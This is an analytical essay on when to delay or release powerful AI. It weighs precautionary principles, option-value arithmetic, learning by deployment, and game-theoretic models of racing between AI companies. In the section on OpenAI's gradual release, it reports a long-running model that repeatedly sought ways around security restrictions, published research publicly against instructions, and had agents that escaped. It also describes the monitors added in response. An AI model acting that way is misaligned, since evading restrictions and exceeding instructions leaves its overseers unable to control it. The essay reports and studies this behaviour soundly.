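Waiting gives hospitals, regulators and governments time to prepare for a new technology, and it can reveal whether the technology is dangerous. Bostrom's basic formula for the best launch date assumes that everyone knows the size of the risk and how fast safety work is reducing it, but developers often don't know whether a new model is dangerous. Waiting can then be worthwhile even if it doesn't make the model safer, as long as somebody uses the time to find out. People who favour early release also want to learn, but they argue that a developer may learn more from watching people use a model than from another year of tests.

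### Weak and strong precaution

Environmental lawyers have argued for decades about how to act on incomplete evidence. Most start from the precautionary principle, the rule that a lack of proof is not a reason to delay protection against serious harm.

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted in 1992. Under it, states facing threats of "serious or irreversible damage" may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This version is weak because it rules out only one excuse for doing nothing. A government could follow it and still decide that a particular measure costs too much.

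The *Wingspread Statement*, which scientists, officials, lawyers and activists wrote in 1998, goes further. It calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens human health or the environment, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Sunstein pointed out in an article for the Cato Institute that this strong version isn't limited to serious or irreversible damage.

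Under the Rio version, a government could require safety tests before a model's release without first proving that the model was dangerous. Under the Wingspread version, the developer would have to show that the model was safe before releasing it, and also before training it or using it internally if an accident at those stages could hurt people outside the company.

Both versions of the precautionary principle are vague. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* lists several open questions, including what counts as serious damage and how plausible a threat must be. The second question matters a great deal for superintelligence, because informed people put the chance of extinction anywhere from almost nothing to more than 10%.

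### When every option is risky

Sunstein (2003) argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that the strong version of the principle "leads in no direction at all". Every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk, so a rule against creating risks forbids them all. A regulator who keeps a drug off the market protects patients from its side effects but leaves them with the disease. The strong principle would likewise forbid both launching superintelligence, which might kill everyone, and delaying it for a long time, which would leave people to die of illnesses it might have cured.

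Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to offer guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. For example, they mind losses more than missed gains and tend to assume that nature is benign.

Precaution can support either waiting or acting quickly, as an American swine flu scare shows. In early 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a strain that resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, and one of them died. According to Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, one member of the government's advisory committee suggested making a vaccine and stockpiling it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. The official in charge thought that distributing it would then take too long. President Ford, who said "you ought to gamble on the side of caution", decided to vaccinate the whole country.

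About 40 million people had received the vaccine when the authorities suspended the programme. Roughly one in 100,000 to 200,000 of them had developed a rare nerve disease, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. The pandemic never came. Vaccinating everyone was a precaution against flu, but stockpiling the vaccine instead would also have been a precaution, against the possible harm from injecting 200 million people with a new vaccine.

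Sunstein's objection is weaker against the burden of proof. Since 1962, American law has required drug companies to show that a new drug is safe and effective before they sell it, and companies still get drugs approved. A burden of proof stops everything only if nobody can meet it. That may be true of superintelligence, because researchers haven't agreed on what evidence would show that it was safe.

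Sunstein himself later defended a narrower rule. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he argued that people should pay extra to keep the option of preventing such harm, much as they pay for insurance, but should also count the risks that the precaution creates. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner set stricter conditions the same year. He would choose the option with the least bad worst case only when nobody has reliable probabilities, the other options could end in disaster, and people care little about the gains they would give up. He also required the threat to be realistic, because otherwise people could justify any precaution by imagining a catastrophe.

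Superintelligence seems to fit most of these conditions, but people care a great deal about curing cancer or ageing. A delay of a few years would only postpone those gains for most people, while a permanent ban would prevent them. Gardiner's rule therefore supports a limited delay much more strongly than a permanent ban.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a problem that makes precaution hard to time. While a technology is new, people can easily change it but can't foresee its harms. By the time the harms are obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is an early British royal commission on motor cars, which thought the cars' most serious problem was dust from untarred roads.

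Collingridge recommended choosing technologies whose mistakes do little damage, show up quickly and are easy to correct, rather than waiting until people can foresee everything.

*Radical Optionality*, an essay on regulating AI, describes the same dilemma for governments. Acting too early may stifle innovation or lock in bad rules, and acting too late may leave them unable to govern the technology at all. They also have less time with AI, because its capabilities advance over months, while earlier technologies took decades to spread. The essay recommends building regulatory capacity now, whether or not one expects AI to go well.

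Some of the dependence that Collingridge worried about already exists. Anthropic would find it hard to stop using a model that writes most of its code. Customers may also have built businesses on a released model, which makes it harder to withdraw.

People warned about losing control of intelligent machines decades before anyone could build a dangerous one, so this harm, unlike those of the motor car, was foreseen. Experts disagree about how likely it is, and more predictions of the same kind won't settle that.

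### Putting a price on keeping a choice open

In 1974 two papers, one by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher and the other by Claude Henry, showed how to value an option that an irreversible decision, such as developing a wilderness, would destroy. A planner who compares only the average costs and benefits will develop the land too readily, because that comparison leaves out what she may learn later. She can act on new information only if she has left the forest standing. Economists use the term "option value" for what she gains by delaying an irreversible choice until she knows more.

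Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being unsafe. Releasing it brings a gain of 10 in each of two periods if it is safe, and a permanent loss of 100 if it isn't.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 | 8 |
| Wait one period and learn the truth | 0.9 × 10 | 9 |
| Wait one period with an even chance of learning the truth | 0.5 × 9 | 4.5 |

A developer that learns whether the model is safe will release it only if it is, so waiting gives up one period of benefits but avoids the loss. If the developer learns nothing, releasing for the remaining period would be worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so it should drop the model. Waiting is better than immediate release only if the chance of learning whether the model is safe is above 8/9, or about 89%.

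This result depends on the size of the possible loss. If the loss were 1,000, releasing now would be worth −82, and waiting would be better even if it rarely revealed anything, because the developer could always decide not to release. If the loss were 50, releasing now would be worth 13, and even a delay that was certain to reveal the truth would be a mistake. Someone who thinks of AI as ordinary software and someone who thinks it could kill everyone can therefore agree about how much they would learn from a delay and still disagree about whether to wait.

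To be worthwhile, waiting also has to produce information. A company that postpones a release for six months but runs no new tests loses six months of benefits without learning anything.

Instead of releasing the model to everyone or waiting, the developer can start small. Suppose it gives the model to a tenth of its users for the first period and learns from their experience whether the model is safe. If a tenth of the users means a tenth of the benefit and a tenth of the harm, this is worth 0.9 × (1 + 10) − 0.1 × 10 = 8.9. That is nearly as good as waiting when the developer is certain to learn whether the model is safe, and almost twice as good as waiting with an even chance of learning it. But if the model can do all its damage from a single computer, the small release is worth 0.9 × 11 − 0.1 × 100 = −0.1, which is worse than never releasing it.

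### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

Economists disagree about whether people learn more about AI's harms by waiting or by using it. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a society that adopts a technology such as generative AI sector by sector while learning about the risk of misuse. In their model, the best path is gradual, typically slow at first and faster later. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, because the damage it could do also grows faster.

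In *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, Gans (2025) objects that the conclusion depends on how society learns about harm. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that evidence arrives over time, however little people use the technology, which Gans calls "lab learning". In his own model, people discover harm by using the technology, and more use makes discovery more likely.

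In Gans's model, a single planner chooses how much AI to adopt in each of two periods. Full adoption brings a benefit b per period. If the technology is harmful, which has probability μ, it also does damage d, which is larger than b. When people can undo adoption, a planner who adopts fully learns the truth after one period and stops if the news is bad. Without discounting, this is worth

b − μd + (1 − μ)b

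which is positive if μ is below 2b/(b + d). (An early draft of the article prints a minus sign in that denominator, but the payoff gives a plus.) If b is 10 and d is 50, a planner who expected to learn nothing would adopt AI only if the chance of harm were below 20%. The chance to learn raises that limit to 33%. At 30%, for example, she expects to lose 5 in the first period and gain 7 in the second.

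Gans compares this with learning in the lab and with a technology that people can't abandon once they adopt it. In the table, an optimist is someone who would adopt AI even if she expected to learn nothing more.

| How people learn | Effect on early adoption if they can undo it | Effect if they can't |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Faster | Slower for optimists, sometimes faster for pessimists |
| In the laboratory | None | Slower for optimists, none for pessimists |

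Gans argues that learning in the lab works best when lab conditions resemble those outside, as they often do for drugs and building materials. It works less well when people change their behaviour in response to the technology. A social media algorithm might look safe in a short test but harm its users after a year. He also finds that spending money to limit harm makes early adoption of AI less useful as a way to learn, because less harm is left to discover and avoid.

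The case for adopting AI quickly in order to learn depends on two of Gans's assumptions. One is that damage grows in proportion to use, so a little use does only a little damage. The other is that harm tends to appear soon, so the planner can treat the absence of visible harm as evidence of safety. Asbestos violated the second assumption. The cancers it causes can take decades to appear, so years of use without visible harm were little evidence that it was safe. According to the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, the first clear and credible warning about asbestos came in 1898. Britain did not ban it completely until 1999.

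Gans's model, which he doesn't claim covers everything, has one planner instead of competing companies or countries, and it leaves out the concentration of power. In his opinion piece *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans recommends small experiments that identify harms while people can still limit the damage. This is much closer to giving an AI model to a tenth of users than to releasing it everywhere.

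### OpenAI's case for gradual release

OpenAI calls its own version of learning by doing iterative deployment. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden jump. In that case, experience with existing models would teach little about AGI, and it made sense to treat each model with more caution than its abilities seemed to need. The company now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, each of which can help it make the next one safe. On this view, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", and gradual release also gives society time to adapt. OpenAI accepts that the risks of some future models may outweigh their benefits, in which case it might limit such a model to trusted users or release only the tools and discoveries the model produced.

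Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, criticised this account. Fortune (2025) reports his view that it subtly favours releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. That would reverse the Wingspread rule, since critics would have to prove danger before the company had to hold back. Brundage also accused OpenAI of rewriting its history. The company released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages during 2019, starting with the smallest version, which looks very like the gradual approach it now recommends. Yet it presents its decision to withhold GPT-2 as a product of the old belief in sudden jumps.

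The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* replies that continuous progress need not be slow. OpenAI predicts that the world after AGI will probably differ more from today's than today's does from the 1500s, and it expects the transformation to start within a few years. At that pace, lessons from one model may be out of date before anyone has applied them to the next. The essay also argues that scientists aren't obliged to run an experiment that would probably kill everyone. It says a company that thinks its product could cause extinction should have to show that it won't, which amounts to the Wingspread rule for catastrophic risks.

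OpenAI's argument is strongest for harms such as fraud and bad advice. These tend to grow with the number of users, and the company can change or withdraw the model when it notices them. The argument is weak for a system that could escape human control, since even a small first release might be enough for it to escape.

The best evidence for learning by deployment comes from inside OpenAI. The company's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes how a limited group used a model that can work alone for long periods. Under monitoring, the model behaved in ways that earlier tests had missed, including persistently looking for ways around security restrictions. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to keep better track of its instructions, and added a monitor that reviews a whole sequence of actions instead of one at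 a time. When the company replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged that the actions they missed were minor. It then restored limited access.

OpenAI might not have learned this by waiting, because its existing tests had not predicted the problem. But it learned from a small group of monitored users, so the episode supports limited internal deployment much more than public release. Internal use wasn't fully reversible either. The model published a research result on a public website, although it had been told to share it only inside the company. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other people had already started using the method.

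That leak was harmless, but OpenAI disclosed the more serious escape of its agents the day after it published its account of the leak. The economic models treat laboratory learning as slow and safe, but it isn't safe with AI agents that can break out of a test.

### Warnings that people ignored

History might show whether societies usually act too late or too early. The European Environment Agency's 2001 report collects hazards that people recognised too late. Doctors reported injuries from radiation as early as 1896, and a clear warning about CFCs, the gases that damaged the ozone layer, came in 1974. The agency suggests that governments hesitated because prevention usually has a tangible cost that falls soon and on identifiable people, whereas the harm from doing nothing tends to come later and be spread more widely.

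The case of CFCs turned out better than that of asbestos. Companies had substitutes, and the damage was reversible. In 1987, thirteen years after the warning, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut CFC production, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

The report's 14 case studies cover only what the European Environment Agency later called "a selection" of hazards, nearly all of which turned out to be real. They show that ignoring a good warning can do great harm, but not how many warnings are good, because a false alarm would not have been chosen. Hansen and Tickner say the editors did invite industry representatives to submit cases of needless precaution, but no suitable ones emerged.

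### The search for false alarms

For the agency's second volume, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts to look for false alarms. They found 88 cases in which somebody had complained of unnecessary regulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the risk did not exist. Their list of cases gives the following totals.

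| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence is still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| Nobody regulated it | 11 |
| Critics looked at too few kinds of harm | 7 |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

The four false alarms were the swine flu campaign, a 1977 decision to put cancer warnings on the sweetener saccharin, American reluctance to approve irradiated food, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned.

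Hansen and Tickner conclude that people worry too much about false alarms, but their sample consists of complaints, most of them from a few writers who thought there was too much regulation. The figure of four in 88 therefore doesn't measure how often precautionary rules prove unnecessary. A fair estimate would have to start from all such rules, or a random sample of them. The sample does show that these writers chose many bad examples, since nearly a third of their supposed false alarms were real dangers, including acid rain and lung cancer from second-hand smoke.

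The share of false alarms depends on how the undecided cases are counted. Among the cases that ended as a real risk or a false alarm, 4 of 32, or one in eight, were false alarms. If every undecided case turned out to be harmless, false alarms could reach 36 of 88. Some undecided cases have already become clearer. The list treats genetically modified organisms as undecided, but in 2016 the US National Academies found no evidence that the modified crops then on sale were riskier to eat than conventional ones. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort some of the cases differently.

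Their definition also leaves out some of the harm that alarms cause. They exclude the scare over the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine because no government restricted the vaccine, although fewer British parents had their children vaccinated. A medicine delayed three years because regulators wanted more data wouldn't normally appear on such a list either, since it can be delayed without anyone claiming that it is dangerous.

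### What caution has cost

Calestous Juma collected cases on the other side in *Innovation and Its Enemies* (2016), a history of resistance to technologies from coffee to genetically modified salmon. American dairy interests spent decades getting legislators to tax margarine and restrict its colour, partly by questioning whether it was wholesome. The company behind the salmon applied for approval in 1995 and received it in 2015. Juma argues that resistance often comes from people who fear losing income, status or a way of life, even when they talk about safety.

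His cases have the opposite bias to the European Environment Agency's. Most of them are innovations that survived and now look useful, which makes their opponents look foolish. Technologies that people stopped for good reason are unlikely to appear among them. His explanation could apply to critics of AI who fear for their jobs, but hardly to the AI companies' employees who signed the pacing petition.

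The evidence on medicines is better because economists can study drug approvals in general instead of picking memorable cases. The 1962 American drug law followed the thalidomide disaster, in which a sedative harmed more than 10,000 babies. Very few of them were in the United States, where a cautious official, Frances Kelsey, had refused to approve the drug. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the law had cut the flow of new drugs by more than half and cost patients more than it saved them.

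In 1992 the United States began charging drug companies fees to pay for faster reviews. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that quicker access to drugs had saved at least 140,000 years of life, while drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons had taken at most about 56,000. The fees paid for more reviewers, and companies still had to show that their drugs were safe and effective. The government therefore shortened the wait without giving up its option value, which comes from learning more before deciding. Governments could do something similar for AI by paying for more people to test models before release.

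Hansen and Tickner argue that the collapse in American nuclear plant construction began before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, as borrowing became expensive and demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected. By late 1975, utilities had already deferred 122 of 191 planned plants and cancelled nine. They are responding to critics of precaution, who often blame it for ending construction after the accident. Safety rules also raised construction costs, and researchers still argue about how much of the decline those rules explain.

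The harm from caution is easier to see in Japan, because the reactors already existed. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut down its nuclear power stations and burned more fossil fuel. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that electricity prices rose, people used less heating, and the extra deaths in cold weather outnumbered the deaths from the accident.

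The closest equivalent in AI would be withdrawing models that people already rely on. Delaying the training of the next model is more like postponing an order for a new reactor.

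## How competition changes the balance between speed and safety

A company that postpones a training run or a release gives up revenue but may learn more about its model. If it has a rival, it may also lose its lead, and the rival may go ahead with something just as dangerous. Economists and philosophers have modelled this problem, and a few researchers have tested it in experiments with volunteers. There is less evidence from real companies, and some of it suggests that competition can make products better.

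### Two companies and one prize

Suppose two companies are each deciding whether to develop a powerful AI carefully or fast. Going fast could mean skipping time-consuming checks during training, internal use or release. The winner gets a prize worth 100, provided there is no catastrophe. If there is one, each company loses L, whichever of them caused it.

- If both are careful, the chance of catastrophe is 2% and each is equally likely to win.
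- If only one is fast, the chance of catastrophe is 10% and the fast company wins 80% of the time.
- If both are fast, the chance of catastrophe is 20% and each is again equally likely to win.

If its rival is careful, a company's expected payoff is 0.98 × 50 − 0.02L for being careful and 0.9 × 80 − 0.1L for moving fast. If its rival moves fast, the payoff is 0.9 × 20 − 0.1L for being careful and 0.8 × 50 − 0.2L for moving fast. The table shows these payoffs at three values of L.

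| Company's choice | Rival's choice | L = 200 | L = 250 | L = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 45 | 44 | 43 |
| Fast | Careful | 52 | 47 | 42 |
| Careful | Fast | −2 | −7 | −12 |
| Fast | Fast | 0 | −10 | −20 |

When L is 200, the companies face a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by going fast whatever its rival does. Both therefore go fast without misjudging anything, and each has an expected payoff of zero. If both had been careful, each would have had an expected payoff of 45, and the chance of catastrophe would have been a tenth as high.

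When L is 250, the companies are playing a game of chicken, in which each wants to go fast if the other is careful and to be careful if the other goes fast. A company does best if it can convince its rival that it will never slow down, so both have a reason to look reckless. If neither can convince the other, then in equilibrium each goes fast half the time, and the average chance of catastrophe is 10.5%.

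The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to chicken at L = 220. Above L = 287.5, including at L = 300, care is the best choice whatever the rival does.

So whether a rival makes recklessness profitable depends partly on how much the company itself stands to lose. Because of limited liability, a catastrophe might cost shareholders less than 220 even if it cost the rest of the world far more.

Competition does more damage when the competitors are also too optimistic about risk. Suppose L is really 300, but both companies think every risk is half its true size. They would value speed at 61 and care at 46.5 against a careful rival, and speed at 15 and care at 4 against a fast one. Both would go fast, believing they were in a prisoner's dilemma, when in fact care would have been better for each of them.

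Overrating the prize has a similar effect. If the prize were worth 60 instead of 100, care would be the best choice even with L at 200. People who favour racing to build AGI usually describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this, partly by arguing that they may overestimate what the winner would gain.

### Cutting corners to get ahead

Real companies can choose among many levels of safety, and *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) models this choice. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

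A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward the rival. When e = 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take the case in which no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. All of them choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. But it also makes a disaster more likely by ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when

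s = μ/(en)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. The risk of disaster is 1 − s. When μ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners, so teams take fewer risks. The table uses the formulas in the paper to work out the risk for μ = 2.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
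| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, the danger rises with the number of teams and the enmity between them. They were surprised to find that it also rises when teams know more about each other's progress. A leading team that can see a strong rival just behind it has a reason to skimp on safety, although one that knows it is far ahead can be careful without losing its lead.

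Extra teams can occasionally make the race safer. When teams know only their own capability, weak teams take the most risks, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be weak. If μ is 5 and e is 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

In the model, a team that knows its own capability can improve its chances of winning only by cutting corners, and only the winner can cause a disaster. The second assumption is doubtful because OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026 even though OpenAI had not won any race.

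### More companies and more money

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that each divide their resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed improves a company's chance of reaching AGI first but leaves less for making AGI safe. If the same total resources are split among more companies, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI tends to arrive sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe once it arrives.

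Once the number of companies passes a certain point, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. A company that drops out will still suffer from a rival's catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and hope to win, as Wioletta Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she works. The two-company game gives a similar result when L is 210. If both companies go fast, each expects to lose 2, but if only one switched to being careful, it would expect to lose 3.

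*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the term "suicide region" for conditions in which companies invest and deploy as quickly as they can despite an expected loss. A RAND model suggests that the incentives in international competition will also keep favouring acceleration.

Competitive pressure could explain why some executives warn about AI while spending billions on it. Their warnings need not be advertising. Competition also gives them an honest reason to ask for regulation, because a company that would like to be careful, but only if its rivals are too, gains from a rule that binds everyone. They could still be asking for regulation to keep newcomers out.

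In this model, giving every company more resources always brings AGI closer, but it doesn't always make it more dangerous. When there are few companies, they use some of the extra resources for safety, and the risk that AGI causes a catastrophe falls. Above the critical number of companies, the risk rises. A government that restricted computing power in a market with only a few companies could therefore delay AGI but make it less safe.

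In 1990 the economist Nancy Rose found that American airlines with lower profits tended to have more accidents afterwards, especially the smaller airlines. This is some evidence that a shortage of money can harm safety. Frontier AI developers have raised enormous sums, though, so a shortage of money is an unlikely reason for any of them to skip a test.

### How much of the speed comes from rivalry

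Companies might hurry even without rivals, because they want revenue sooner or because most of the harm would fall on others. Gan (2026) tries to separate these motives in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Gan's model covers the period between an AI that can automate machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field.

Three companies racing each other get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they adopted a common limit on the share of computing power used for capability research, set to serve their joint interests, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 4.1%.

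The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the model's results don't confirm them. Gan assumed that racing companies put half their computing power into capability research, then calculated how strong their desire to win would have to be to explain that choice. At that pace, slowing down by a month would reduce the total hazard by about 8.3 percentage points. Impatience and the harm that falls on others could justify a company giving up only 0.75 points of that reduction to save a month, so the desire to beat rivals has to account for the rest.

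How much rivalry adds to the risk of catastrophe depends on how dangerous AI is assumed to be. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, rivalry explains 65% of the difference in risk between racing and a common limit, averaged over two ways of doing the calculation. If that chance is 25%, rivalry explains 44%, and the harm that companies impose on one another matters more.

If all three companies halved the share of computing power they gave to research, they would finish only about four months later, in 22 months instead of 18, because total computing power keeps growing. If one company did so alone, its rivals would slow down only partially.

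Delay can also increase risk. Gan distinguishes the danger of training a stronger model from the danger of using an existing one. A slower pace gives safety researchers more time before each new model, but it also means people use each existing model for longer. If all the danger came from use, slowing down could increase the total risk.

### Seeing whether a rival has stopped

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce a pause. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, quote this exchange and ask what two companies would need in order to stop.

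In this model of two competing companies, each advance raises a company's profits but adds a chance of a disaster that would end both companies' profits. If another month of development would raise profits by 3% and carry a 1% chance of disaster, a company continues. If it would raise profits by 1% and carry a 3% chance of disaster, the company would rather stop, as long as its rival stops too. Only development creates risk, so the companies can stop developing and still safely sell what they have already built.

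When each company can immediately see the other stop, both stop by the time the danger outweighs the extra profit. But if it takes time to notice, a company that stops may give its rival a long head start. If the delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

If each company suspects strongly enough that the other is the kind that never stops, they race to disaster. Fudenberg and Koh also find that somewhat better monitoring can make things worse when trust is moderate, because each company is tempted to let the other stop first, though very fast monitoring removes this temptation.

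This result is compatible with the finding that information makes races more dangerous, because the two models concern different kinds of information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how capable their rivals are, while in Fudenberg and Koh's, companies learn whether a rival has stopped. Competitors can learn a good deal about a developer's capability from an AI model it releases, but almost nothing about whether it is training a stronger one, which they would need to know to stop safely.

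### A race between volunteers

All these models assume that people respond to the incentives. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online, paired them and asked each to run a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them a step and a half.

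Unsafe choices also earned more points immediately. They earned 2.4 against a safe opponent and 2 against an unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for safe choices. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and nobody knew in advance when it would end. The player ahead at the end received 100 points, and tied players received 50 each.

The winner, or each player in a tie, then risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen the unsafe option, multiplied by their group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

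In an average race, two players who always chose safe would earn 59 points each. Two who always chose unsafe could expect about 61 points each when the maximum risk was 10%, 27 when it was 60% and 7 when it was 90%. Mutual recklessness therefore lowered expected earnings only in the two riskier groups.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before the experiment, and the data supported none of them. People chose the unsafe option about as often with the 90% maximum as with the 60% maximum. How much risk a person accepted in a separate gambling task didn't predict their choices in the race either. The researchers added the 10% group later.

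A further search for patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants found that people tended to copy their opponents. For a player who was level and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played unsafe rather than safe (a coefficient of 0.607, p = 0.002).

The result about falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. When both players had just played safe, each step of advantage lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter (p = 0.048). This effect was not statistically significant without an adjustment for the player's first move (p = 0.113). Being ahead didn't seem to make players more cautious if they had just made an unsafe choice.

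Both patterns came from exploring the data after the planned tests had failed, so they need confirmation in a new experiment. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether people would have acted more safely without one. Players who took risks endangered only their own earnings, whereas an AI company may endanger everybody.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had language models play the game. Over the first five rounds, the human volunteers had chosen the unsafe option 56% of the time. GPT-5-nano chose it 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22% and Claude Opus 5 33%, while three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average at 54%, but its sequences of choices looked different from the volunteers'.

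Some models clearly showed the human habit of copying an opponent, and others did not. Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players, and unsafe choices did not rise steadily with the number of competitors. With no instructions about its character, GPT-5-nano took more risks in last place (33%) than in the lead (20%). When the prompt gave it a risk-loving character, it took more risks when leading (63%) than when trailing (50%).

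The models may not have understood the game they were playing. In a detailed check, one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the new state of the race only 22% of the time. Stronger models may do much better, but these results are still better evidence of how models react to a prompt than of how the companies that built them will behave.

### Reports of shorter tests

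*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts on AI risks in late 2025, asking them to rate 24 risks over the next five years. Competitive dynamics, or racing, tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5. The experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe if companies and governments carried on as usual, and less than 10% if they took practical precautions. Either a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, so these figures shouldn't be read as chances of extinction.

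The most direct evidence of what competition has done so far, as opposed to opinions about what it will do, comes from press reports based on leaks. In January 2023, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the *New York Times* described a Google presentation that proposed to "recalibrate" how much risk the company would accept when releasing AI. In July 2024, the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had compressed safety tests for GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date.

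The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to examine new models. Testers had six months for GPT-4, and one said that some of the model's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. The newspaper's sources blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI responded that automation had made its tests more efficient.

OpenAI knew it was in a race and had a launch date to meet, and several people close to the work thought the tests had suffered, although most of those who complained were anonymous and a shorter test isn't necessarily worse. The reports concern tests before release, so they are little evidence of how carefully a company checks a model before its own staff start using it, when there may be no launch date and no outside tester.

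### Safety policies that mention rivals

Some companies' safety policies account for competition. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if another safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. But in April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out the safeguards its models need. The clause allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

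Under its own conditions, OpenAI must confirm that the danger in the world has really changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more cautious than the rival. These conditions would limit how far standards could fall, although OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them.

Anthropic's policy has moved in the same direction. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company had committed to pausing development if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. But a footnote in the October 2024 version of the policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones, reasoning that its own models would then add little to the danger.

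In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive as saying it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) calls this a "collective action problem". If one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

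Anthropic now makes three promises that depend on its competitors:

- If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that the catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it loses its significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all its close competitors have contained the risk, it will delay until its own safety is at least as good.
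- If a competitor finds a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

None of these covers a close race against a careless competitor, where a promise would be hardest to keep and might matter most. A revision in April 2026 made clear that Anthropic may still consider pausing in other cases, but it did not commit the company to doing so.

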